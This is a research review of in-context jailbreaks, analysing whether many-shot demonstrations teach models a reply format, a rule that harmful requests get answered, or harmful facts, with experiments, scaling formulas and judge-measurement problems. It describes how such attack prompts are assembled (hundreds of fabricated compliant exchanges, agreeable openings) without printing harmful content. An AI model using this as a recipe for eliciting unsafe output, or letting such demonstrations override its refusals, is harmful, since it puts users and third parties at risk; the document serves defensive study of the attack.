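# Do in-context jailbreak demonstrations teach a response format or harmful content?

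## What a jailbreak demonstration contains

A large language model continues text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far, picking one, and repeating. Developers train the model further to make it a chat assistant, and part of this training teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They train it on conversations in which an assistant declines to help with fraud or weapons, for example, and then reinforce these refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards the replies they want. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer despite this training.

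Chat training uses a fixed layout, as Ackerman and Panickssery explain in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025). Special markers called role tags show which text comes from the user, which from the assistant, and which from the system, a role that carries standing instructions. User text may contain anything, including harmful requests. The training optimises the assistant text, so that text usually shows an assistant behaving as the developer wants.

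Language models can also pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and each example a demonstration or a shot. Given a list of English words with their French translations, a capable model will translate the next English word, even without being told to.

A jailbreak by demonstration uses a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt against its refusal training. The prompt shows an assistant answering requests that the model would normally refuse, and ends with the real request. If the model answers, the examples have changed its behaviour. It may have copied the form of the replies, inferred a rule that harmful requests get answered in this conversation, or used harmful facts from the examples. Knowing which of these happened would help in preventing the effect, but the standard experiments cannot distinguish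 between them.

### From a few demonstrations to hundreds

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, drew twenty harmful requests at random from AdvBench, a benchmark of about 500 such requests, and paired each with a harmful answer. They placed one to twenty of these demonstrations before a test request from the same benchmark. One demonstration had no effect on OpenAI's GPT-4, but its rate of harmful answers rose to 1% with five, 46% with ten and 81% with twenty. Vicuna, a small open model, went from 1% with no demonstrations to 87% with ten. The three small open models in the study had room for only ten or fifteen demonstrations, because they accept about 4,000 tokens at a time. Wei and colleagues also tested refusal demonstrations, each a harmful request followed by a refusal, and found that one or two made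 several other jailbreaks less effective.

The limit on prompt length soon rose. At the start of 2023 a typical model could read about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and by the spring of 2024 some could read a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers. Anil, Durmus and colleagues used these longer prompts in the research behind that summary, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024). They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They then shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, added the real question at the end, and sent it all as one message. Many-shot jailbreaking is this use of dozens to hundreds of demonstrations.

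Anil and colleagues' main result is that five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model, while 256 worked consistently. The table shows a more gradual increase in the percentage of Claude 2.0's replies that they counted as harmful, across four categories of harmful request.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
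| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Even at 205 demonstrations, most of the violent requests failed. The attack worked more consistently in two other tests. On yes-or-no questions that probe for psychopathic traits, about 128 demonstrations brought the rate of answers showing those traits close to 100% in all five models studied (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B). When the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight demonstrations and over 90% of the time after 256.

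All five models are now old, and newer ones vary considerably in how susceptible they are. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested four more recent open models with up to 128 demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B kept refusing almost every time, while the other three complied to different degrees.

### The power law

In the top rows of the table nearly every entry is zero or close to it, so counting harmful replies cannot show whether the fourth demonstration had any effect. Anil and colleagues therefore took a second measurement. They fixed a particular harmful reply in advance and computed the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. Such probabilities are minute for a reply of any length, so they worked with the negative logarithm, which gets smaller as the reply gets likelier. On every task they tried,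 its average followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n demonstrations)] = C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of demonstrations, P is the probability of the fixed reply, and E is an average over many requests and many draws of demonstrations. K is the value the curve approaches as n grows without limit. With one demonstration, the right-hand side equals C + K, so C sets how far above K the curve starts. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as n increases. If K is zero, the graph is a straight line with slope −α on logarithmic axes.

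Each new demonstration has a smaller effect than the one before, and the effect shrinks at a predictable rate. To halve the remaining distance to the floor, an attacker has to multiply the number of demonstrations by 2^(1/α). As an illustration, that factor would be 4 if α were 0.5 and 1,024 if α were 0.1. The formula breaks down at n = 0, where the first term becomes infinite. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues try a variant, C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, which adds a fitted constant n_c and stays finite at n = 0.

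Harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of curve. Anil and colleagues found it on six ordinary question-answering and reasoning tasks, using the base model for Claude 2.0, before any chat training. Ackerman and Panickssery found it again for jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. This is fair evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning from harmful material. It does little to settle what the model learns, because in-context learning can pick up a layout as well as a task, and a curve of this shape would be consistent with either.

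### One demonstration, taken apart

A harmful compliance demonstration is a harmful request followed by a reply that answers it. Suppose developers had trained a model to refuse all questions about folding paper boats. In a demonstration, the user would ask how to fold one, and the assistant would reply "Of course, here are the steps" and give a numbered list. At least six features of that exchange could affect what the model does next.

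- The role tags present the question as a user's and the list as the assistant's own earlier words. Set-ups differ even here: Anil and colleagues put the whole dialogue inside one message, while Dai and Patel supplied their demonstrations as earlier turns of a real conversation.
- The response format is the form of the reply apart from its subject: the agreeable opening, the numbered steps, the number of words.
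- The request is harmful, which in this example means that it concerns paper boats. The same question about paper hats would be harmless.
- The assistant answered, where it could have declined.
- The reply contains harmful information, namely which corner goes where. Instructions for a boat that falls apart would lack it and could look just the same.
- The exchange takes up space. A hundred tokens of anything would lengthen the prompt by as much.

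An ordinary many-shot experiment changes all six at once. Anil and colleagues built their prompts for the table above by cutting down one long list of exchanges from the left, so their sixteen-demonstration prompt is the eight-demonstration prompt with eight more exchanges in front. This sensibly keeps the final question the same at every size, so the question cannot account for the rise in harmful replies. But each added exchange brings its own role tags, another reply in the same style, another forbidden request, another answer, more harmful information and more tokens, and any of these could explain the rise. Testing more requests, or up to a thousand demonstrations, would make the curve more precise but would not show which of these caused it.

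Some experiments separate some of the features that demonstrations usually combine. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of about 128,000 tokens with either 128 long exchanges or 512 shorter ones, which separates the number of demonstrations from the length of the prompt. In the insult test, every request is harmless, so the model picks up a manner of replying without seeing any forbidden request answered. Claude 2.0 picked it up quickly. But the demonstrations overcame its training in politeness, and the result may not carry over to requests that a model has learned to refuse.

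Anil and colleagues came close to a cleaner test while looking for a defence. They combined harmful and harmless questions with harmful and harmless answers to make four types of demonstration. However, the final question and reply they measured were always of the same type as the demonstrations. For instance, demonstrations with harmless questions and harmless answers were followed by another harmless question and harmless answer. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model continues each pattern, but not how each type of demonstration changes the reply to the same harmful request, which is the comparison that matters here.

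### Two meanings of "harmful content", and several of "format"

The claim that demonstrations teach harmful content can mean that they give the model facts or instructions that would help someone do harm, which the model then uses in its own answer. Anil and colleagues mention that a model that cannot by itself explain how to make a dangerous biochemical might well be able to with several biochemistry textbooks in its prompt. The textbooks would provide the information without showing an assistant answering forbidden requests.

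People who make the claim may also mean that demonstrations convey the answering rule, which is that the assistant answers harmful requests in this context. A demonstration can convey this rule without containing any useful information. For example, the instructions for the boat that falls apart still show an assistant answering a question about paper boats.

The information reading, taken literally, does not fit the usual form of the attack well. Wei and colleagues point out that the demonstrations need not be relevant to the final request. Directions for one crime seldom help much with another, so where unrelated demonstrations succeed, the substance of the model's answer has to come mostly from training. (It is hard to judge how unrelated they were in that study, since the demonstrations and the test requests came from the same benchmark.) The information in a demonstration could still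 matter indirectly. A model might respond more strongly to earlier answers with real substance than to empty ones, because only the substantive answers look like cases of an assistant truly helping. That effect would concern how demonstrations convey the answering rule, and it would not show that the model had learned anything dangerous from its prompt.

"Format" is an even looser term. Writers use it for role tags, the opening words of a reply, and the reply's layout. A prompt can change one of these without the others, for example by changing the role tags but keeping the numbered lists. Here, "response format" means the opening words, layout and length of the reply, but not the role tags.

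The opening words of a demonstration are hard to classify as format or content. Dai and Patel tested two openings, "Answer:" and "Sure I can help with that!". The first is neutral, since a refusal can naturally follow it. The second already promises help, so a model that copies it has begun to comply, and it is unclear whether the model copied a phrase or a decision. More generally, a reply that answers a question does not start with an apology, so every demonstration of harmful compliance also shows the form of a non-refusal. Changing the subject of the demonstrations will not remove this overlap. Removing it requires a neutral mark such as "Answer:", or refusals written in the same layout as the answers.

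### What the measures count

The choice of measure can decide the question before the experiment starts, because some measures register form and others register harm.

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse. Dai and Patel computed it over 1,404 harmful requests, using an open classifier called WildGuard to detect refusals. A model that replies only "Yes, of course" counts as complying, even though its reply is useless. Writers easily overlook this difference between not refusing and providing harmful content. Dai and Patel themselves at one point describe compliance as producing harmful content, though their classifier detects only refusals.

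Cruder judges widen the gap. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak unless it contains one of thirty refusal phrases, is shorter than ten characters, or begins with an error message or a block from the provider. A reply of only "Yes, of course" would therefore count as a success. The judge also misses unusually worded refusals and can misclassify replies that include a refusal phrase but still help. Wei and colleagues knew phrase matching had such problems, so they added a trained classifier as a check and had people settle the cases where the two disagreed.

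The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds the reply harmful. It should exclude replies that agree to help but provide nothing harmful, though how well it does so depends on the judge. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reported that the automated judges of the time greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human raters. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past the refusal training also tended to make the model less capable, so it answered badly instead of refusing. The remedy was a judge that separately records whether the model refused and rates how convincing and how specific the reply was, each on a scale from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the rubric. Neither scale tests whether the instructions in a reply would work.

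Some replies refuse and help at once. They can open with a warning and offer a safer alternative but still include a usable step. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) handles these by treating refusal as an intermediate signal and separately scoring how much the reply enables the harm. Replies that neither refuse nor really help are still hard to judge. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), judges did noticeably worse on a test set with many difficult non-refusals, and using a different judge could change the conclusion about whether a jailbreak had succeeded.

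Two studies can therefore report a "success rate" and mean different things. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, and their instructions to it suggest that a reply which agrees to the request is probably harmful. This pushes their figure towards a compliance rate. The percentages in the table above are similarly ambiguous. Anil and colleagues had Claude 2.0 sort replies into those that refused or pushed back and those that were potentially harmful. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples, but the two categories were close to refusal and non-refusal.

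The power law describes the log-likelihood of a harmful reply. This measure is sensitive, changing long before the model produces a single harmful reply, but it scores a fixed text in full. Anil and colleagues added up the contributions of every token in the reply, including those that carry the layout and tone as well as those that carry the harm. In most of their experiments, they also drew the final question and reply from the same collection as the demonstrations. A model that had learned only how the answers in that collection tend to sound would therefore also give the fixed reply a higher probability.

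So the log-likelihood can improve while behaviour stays the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found that the fixed harmful replies became steadily more likely as they added demonstrations, but the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. They also note that models tend to predict text better as the prompt gets longer, whatever the text. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks on one of their datasets began only when the average negative log-likelihood per token had fallen to about 1.0, so this measure may fall smoothly for a long way before a model gives a harmful reply.

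The format adoption rate is the share of replies that copy a marked feature of the demonstrated replies. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated reply with the same opening and counted how often the model's replies began with it. Of the four measures, this is the most direct measure of copying and the narrowest. A model could copy the numbered lists, tone and length of the demonstrated replies and still score zero, because the measure counts only the marked opening. It also does not measure harm. A reply that begins "Answer:" and then declines counts as format adoption but not as compliance, and Llama-3.1-8B gave many such replies.

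## What demonstrations teach in general, and what each account predicts

Much of what researchers know about demonstrations comes from ordinary tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The parts of these demonstrations are easier to vary separately than the parts of a jailbreak. For example, an experimenter can keep a review but give it the wrong label.

### Wrong labels, right task

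In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt normally contained sixteen demonstrations, each an input followed by its label. They replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, whereas a model that learned the task by matching inputs to labels should have done far worse. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

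Labels that were always wrong often reduced performance only slightly too. On multiple choice, demonstrations with these labels gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, 97% of the usual benefit. On classification, they lowered GPT-J's score by nearly ten points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

Something other than correct labels was therefore helping. Min and colleagues changed three more features to find out what.

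- **The kind of input.** They replaced the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text. This cost 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried.
- **The range of labels.** They used random English words as labels. This cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from an input. It cost at most 2 when they ran the model in reverse, scoring each candidate label by how probable it made the input.
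- **The pairing.** They listed the inputs without labels, or the labels without inputs. The results were close to those with no demonstrations, or worse.

The most extreme result came from MetaICL, a model trained specifically to learn from demonstrations. Unrelated sentences with random labels still gave it 95% of the usual benefit on classification. Min and colleagues conclude that a model can already tell good reviews from bad ones, and that demonstrations mainly indicate which task to do and what an answer looks like. The model learns nothing new in the strict sense, but it does learn in the looser sense of adapting to the inputs, labels and layout in the demonstrations.

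They use "format" to mean the pairing of inputs and labels across the whole prompt, whereas the response format of a jailbreak demonstration is a property of the reply. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a more recent study of models that take audio as input, tested something closer to response format. It shuffled the labels among the demonstrated audio clips and measured how often two models kept to the required output format. Shuffling made speech transcription worse but did not change how often the models kept to the format, so they picked up the form of the answers whether or not the answers were right.

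### When correct labels matter

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that averaging over datasets had hidden large effects. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. On average, the fitted line rose by about 0.31 points of accuracy for each percentage point of correct labels, or about 31 points from all wrong to all correct. The slope reached 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset and was slightly negative on some others. Where it was close to zero, the models could barely do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much.

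Part of the disagreement comes from method. Yoo and colleagues found that having a model predict the input from the label, instead of the label from the input, made it less sensitive to wrong labels, which partly explains the small losses in the earlier study. Their own figures have a weakness too, because corrupting the labels in a dataset where most examples share one label also changes how often each label appears. When they balanced the labels in the demonstrations, the average slope on the unbalanced datasets was still 0.19 for one model and 0.31 for another.

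Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used newer models and a finer measure, the probability the model gives the correct label. Random labels lowered this probability in almost every case where the model could do the task, and Llama-2-70B, their largest Llama-2 model, got worse on all nine tasks. They suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: accuracy is a coarse measure, sixteen demonstrations are few, only one of the models was very large, and performance on some tasks may have been near chance. They also tested whether models could identify which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task no model could have seen in training. Llama-2 models learned it from demonstrations alone. In-context learning can therefore teach a new relation between inputs and answers, even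 if tasks often don't require it.

Jailbreak demonstrations have to do more than that, because they contradict what the model would otherwise do. The closest ordinary test reverses every label, so that good reviews are labelled negative. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), large models followed the reversed labels and scored well below 50% against the true ones, while small models' answers hardly changed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with between one and twelve billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% accuracy after eight correct demonstrations and 52.8% after eight reversed ones. On the two sentiment datasets, about half its answers followed the reversed labels, as random guessing would, so the demonstrations had disrupted the original mapping without teaching the reversed one.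 However, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that some models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks.

### When every demonstration agrees

In the standard jailbreak prompt, the assistant also answers in every demonstration. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, studied the equivalent in classification, where every demonstration has the same label, using six base models (models without chat training) of up to eight billion parameters. The prompt gave eight short descriptions, all labeled "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was at most 12% in every model, against 51% to 86% with a balanced mix of labels. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and one was "dog", but none right when all eight were "cat".

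Liu then replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words. Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence that a model retrieves its answer from the labels it has just seen rather than inferring a task. I think the nonsense-word result is weaker evidence than Liu suggests.

 Anyone who had seen eight descriptions followed by nonsense would sensibly expect more nonsense after the ninth.

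On either reading, a uniform set of demonstrations strongly influences the model, and a single exception can weaken that influence. The effect may be smaller in chat models. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, putting the prompt in the model's chat format cut the accuracy gap between uniform and balanced labels to 18 points, although Liu found that this varied by model family.

### Why a label is a poor stand-in for a refusal

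Random labels do limited damage because the model already leans towards the right answer. A jailbreak has to work against the model's leaning, because developers trained it to refuse. Reversed labels are a closer comparison, but still not a very close one, because the model learns to link praise with the word "positive" from ordinary text, whereas it learns to refuse from later training aimed at harmful requests.

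Classification and jailbreak demonstrations also differ in the form of the answer. A classification label is a word or two from a short list, and the prompt's layout doesn't indicate which label is right. In a jailbreak demonstration, the reply's layout already shows that the assistant is answering, so experimenters cannot separate format from content as easily.

It is also unclear what a "wrong label" would be for an open-ended request. Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple choice, and they point out that extending the work to free text would require replies that do not match their inputs but still look like typical replies. One could do this in a jailbreak prompt by shuffling the answers, so that a question about one crime is followed by the answer to another. The style and the harmful subject matter would stay the same.

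The classification studies show that a model can learn the form of an answer without correct content, and can also learn a new relation between inputs and answers. They cannot show which kind of learning overcomes a refusal.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Wei and colleagues accompany their jailbreak experiments with a theorem that treats demonstrations as evidence about what kind of conversation this is. They write the model's output distribution P as a mixture of two parts:

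P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

P_H is a distribution over harmful text and P_S a distribution over safe text. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and safety training makes it small. Each demonstration is a harmful request q followed by a harmful answer a. Such an answer is more probable under P_H than under P_S, so seeing it shifts weight towards the harmful part. By Bayes' rule, the odds after k demonstrations are:

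odds of P_H to P_S = λ/(1 − λ) × the product of P_H(a|q)/P_S(a|q) over the k demonstrations

Wei and colleagues assume that the natural logarithm of each ratio exceeds some positive number Δ, so each demonstration multiplies the odds by more than e^Δ. They also give every possible reply a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The expected score for the final request then differs from its value under P_H alone by at most (2/λ)e^(−kΔ). Requiring this to be no more than a chosen tolerance ε, and solving for k, gives the theorem:

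k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Suppose λ is 0.001, ε is 0.05 and Δ is 1. The three logarithms are 0.69, 6.91 and 3.00, which sum to 10.6, so 11 demonstrations are enough. If Δ is 0.5, each demonstration provides half as much evidence and 22 are needed. Making the model ten times safer, with λ at 0.0001, would add only two or three demonstrations when Δ is 1, because the number depends on λ only through its logarithm.

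With the same numbers, if each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly e, the weight of the harmful part rises sharply, from about 2% after three demonstrations to 52% after seven and 98% after eleven.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, which may be more than are needed. In this example it gives 11, while a direct calculation from the odds gives 10. The gap is larger for refusal demonstrations, where the theorem uses 1 − λ in place of λ and gives 4, even though a model with λ at 0.001 is already within 0.001 of the safe part's score before it sees any refusal. Wei and colleagues cite the smaller bound as matching their finding that one or two refusals help as a defence, but in this example the bound is four when none are needed.

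### What a harmless exchange does

In the earlier example, the model refuses questions about paper boats but answers questions about paper hats. If both parts of the mixture are equally likely to give the same hat instructions, the ratio for that exchange is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so even a hundred such exchanges would have no effect.

This depends on the ratio being exactly 1. Suppose the safe part declines one hat question in ten, while the harmful part always answers. Each answered hat question then has a ratio of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With λ at 0.001, 66 such exchanges would bring the two parts to even odds. A small difference in how the two parts treat harmless requests could matter in a prompt with hundreds of demonstrations.

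Refusal demonstrations should push the odds back down. Wei and colleagues tested this on Vicuna by placing refusals before the harmful demonstrations:

| Harmful demonstrations | No refusals | One refusal first | Two refusals first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 38% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 59% | 56% |

If each refusal cancelled one harmful demonstration, ten harmful demonstrations and two refusals should work about as well as eight harmful ones alone. The observed 56% lies between the results for five and ten. But the first refusal removed 28 points in that row and the second only 3, which steady cancellation would not suggest. The result could also fall if the model simply copied the wording of the refusals.

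### What the theorem assumes

Wei and colleagues assume that, within each part, the reply depends only on the current request and not on earlier exchanges, so demonstrations can change only the weights of the two parts. A model of this kind could not copy an opening phrase, a numbered layout or a useful fact from an earlier reply. Because this assumption rules out both format copying and the use of harmful information, the theorem cannot be evidence against either.

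The assumption is also false for real models. Dai and Patel saw Llama-3.1-8B copy the opening "Answer:" from its demonstrations and then refuse. Under the theorem, these demonstrations could make refusals rarer but could not change how a refusal begins.

Another assumption is that every request is equally probable under both parts, whatever came before it. This seems doubtful, since another harmful request is likely in a conversation full of harmful answers. Without this assumption, a harmful request could by itself shift the odds between the two parts, even if a refusal followed.

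With a fixed minimum Δ, even the hundredth demonstration multiplies the odds by at least e^Δ, so the negative log-likelihood of a harmful reply should approach its floor exponentially. But Anil and colleagues measured a power law, which is much slower.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a more flexible law of the same type to real models in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. Their law has a prior weight for each kind of behaviour, like λ here, and an extra coefficient for how much the model learns from each example. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on several tasks, including many-shot jailbreaking. The chat version had a lower prior weight on harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still brought the fitted weight close to its maximum. On this reading, safety training made the model less likely to start with harmful behaviour but left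 it just as able to pick it up from the prompt.

This reading assumes that the Bayesian law is correct, which the fit cannot establish because other curves fit about as well. Across seven chat models, the average normalised error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it.

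### A model of sudden change

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the idea of accumulating evidence but let each new demonstration count for less. Their formula gives the log odds that the model favours a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, over its absence:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations. The constant b is the log odds before any demonstrations, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the effect of each new demonstration shrinks. The term a·m represents activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal activations with strength m. The probability of a reply that fits the concept is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). With no steering and α at zero, the formula reduces to a mixture like the one in the theorem,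 where b is ln(λ/(1 − λ)) and each demonstration adds a fixed amount γ to the log odds.

The log odds rise smoothly, but the probability does not. Take b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 as an illustration, with no steering. The probability is about 5% after nine demonstrations, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81. The crossover, where the log odds reach zero, comes at:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the illustration, N* is 6², or 36. Steering that added 2 to the log odds would lower it to 4², or 16. An experimenter who stopped at nine demonstrations, below both values, might conclude that the model was nearly immune.

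Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 demonstrations. The model had to answer whether it would make a given statement, and the demonstrated answers all fitted one of five personas. Three personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two were forms of nihilism. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and measured crossovers at 0.97. The formula did about as well on Llama-3.1-70B, which took up the personas after only a few demonstrations.

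They also tried reversed sentiment labels, where the correlation was 0.96. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned these too, but needed far more demonstrations than for the personas. This may explain why Krishna Kumar saw the same model reach only chance level with eight demonstrations.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to each dataset and held out some steering strengths, so they tested how well the formula fills gaps within a dataset without testing it on a new persona. They also fitted averages over many prompts, not individual replies.

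The design of the personas matters more here than the fit of the formula. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half. A model that only repeated one word would have been right half the time, but the models gave the matching answer almost every time, so they must have learned something about how answers relate to statements. This is good evidence that demonstrations can convey a rule that goes against a model's training, and that the effect need not be copying. But none of the questions was a harmful request, and the model never had to choose between answering and refusing. The formula also doesn't specify what the concept is, so it could describe the growing adoption of a numbered layout just as well as a growing tendency to answer harmful requests.

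### Four accounts and their predictions

There are four main accounts of what jailbreak demonstrations teach. The format account holds that the model copies the form of the demonstrated replies, and that a form that begins directly with an answer makes a refusal unlikely. Under the general compliance account, the model learns that the assistant does whatever the user asks. Under the narrower answering-rule account, it learns that the assistant answers harmful requests in this context. The fourth account is that the model takes harmful information from the demonstrations and uses it in its reply.

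Benign compliance demonstrations best distinguish these accounts. If they raise the compliance rate on harmful requests (amplification), that favours the format or general compliance account. The answering rule predicts little or no change, apart from the small effect that an overcautious safe part would allow. A fall in the rate (dilution) would suggest that the model responds to the share of harmful demonstrations, or to how recent they are, rather than simply adding up the evidence. Varying the numbers of harmful and harmless demonstrations separately could test this.

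Refusal demonstrations distinguish between the accounts less well, because three of the four predict a fall in compliance with harmful requests. The format account predicts no fall if the refusals use the same opening and layout as the answers. A model that has learned general unhelpfulness from the refusals should also start declining harmless requests, unlike one that has learned a rule about harmful requests.

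Comparing demonstrations on an unrelated harmful topic with benign demonstrations in the same format shows whether harmfulness itself matters. Only the answering rule predicts a larger effect from the harmful ones. Changing the format while keeping the substance tests copying directly, especially if the new format works for both refusals and answers.

The accounts can also be true at the same time, and their relative importance can differ between models. The harmful-information account differs from the others because it mainly concerns how useful a reply is, which a compliance rate doesn't measure. The table shows what each account predicts on its own. Unless stated otherwise, the predictions are for the compliance rate on harmful test requests.

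| Account | Add benign demonstrations | Add refusal demonstrations | Add harmful demonstrations on another topic | Change the format of the demonstrated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Rises if the replies share the answers' format | Falls with ordinary refusal wording, but not if the refusals share the answers' format | Rises as much as with benign demonstrations in the same format | Falls if the new format suits a refusal equally well |
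| General compliance | Rises | Falls, and the model also declines more harmless requests | Rises as much as with benign demonstrations | No change |
| Answering rule | Little or no change | Falls, with harmless requests unaffected | Rises more than with benign demonstrations | No change |
| Harmful information | No change | No change | No change, and the reply becomes no more useful | No change, and the reply stays as useful |

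## Whether harmful demonstrations do more than harmless ones

Dai and Patel mixed controlled numbers of harmful demonstrations and benign ones, in which an assistant helps with a harmless request, and measured how often four models then complied with a harmful request. They knew of no earlier study that had isolated the effect of the benign demonstrations.

### The experiment

Dai and Patel tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. For the harmful demonstrations, they started from RedTeam-2K, a collection of about 2,000 harmful requests, and had a larger model remove any that were not explicitly harmful. The final pool held 1,492 demonstrations. The harmless requests came mainly from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the replies to both kinds of request, so their style should be fairly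 similar. Each demonstration was at most 2,000 characters long.

The 1,404 test requests came from three other benchmarks. Each request went to the model twice in every condition, each time with a new random draw of demonstrations, giving 2,808 replies per condition. In each prompt, the harmless demonstrations came before the harmful ones. The compliance rate, based on WildGuard's judgements, measures whether the model refused, not whether its reply was harmful.

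Let N_h be the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b the number of benign ones. Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about the compliance rate. Under the total-count hypothesis, the rate depends only on N_h + N_b, so a harmless exchange has the same effect as a harmful one. This would happen if the model had learned general compliance, or if it only copied a format common to both kinds of reply. Under the harmful-count hypothesis, the rate depends only on N_h, because the model already answers harmless requests and learns nothing from seeing more of them answered. This fits the answering rule. Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter, but not necessarily equally. Harmless exchanges could then raise harmful compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

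### Holding the total fixed

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share from zero to one in steps of a quarter. If only the total mattered, the compliance rate would be the same at every share. They tested this with a chi-squared test, which checks whether several rates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Because they ran six tests per model, one for each total, they required a p-value below 0.05/6, or 0.0083.

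Llama, OLMo and Gemma met this threshold at every total number of demonstrations, and their compliance generally rose with the harmful share. With 64 demonstrations, for example, Llama complied with about 23% of the test requests when a quarter of the demonstrations were harmful, 41% when half were, and 51% when three quarters were.

GPT-OSS-20B's results hardly changed with the share of harmful demonstrations. Its p-values fell below the threshold at totals of 8, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations, so Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for this model too. But with 2,808 replies at each share, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

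UltraChat requests differ from harmful ones in subject, wording and length, and any of these differences could have produced the result. In an appendix, Dai and Patel therefore repeated the test with two other sources of harmless requests. For the first, a model rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with roughly the same sentence structure. For example, a question about building a bomb became one about building a PC. Dai and Patel also shortened these demonstrations to match the length of the harmful ones more closely. The second source was OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects and that overcautious models tend to refuse.

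The pattern held for Llama, OLMo and Gemma, except that OLMo missed the threshold with four demonstrations when the harmless requests came from OR-Bench. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rewrites removed the effect. Its lowest p-value at any total was 0.032, above the threshold of 0.0083. The claim that every model distinguishes harmful from harmless demonstrations is therefore well supported for three models but doubtful for GPT-OSS-20B, which may respond too little to any demonstration for a difference to show.

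For those three models, the rewrites are strong evidence against the view that demonstrations teach only a response format. The same model wrote the replies, the requests had similar structures, and the assistant helped every time, yet the harmful demonstrations had a larger effect. General compliance alone does not explain this difference either. However, in the harmful demonstrations the assistant answers a harmful request, and its reply may also contain harmful information. The rewrites change both features at once, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

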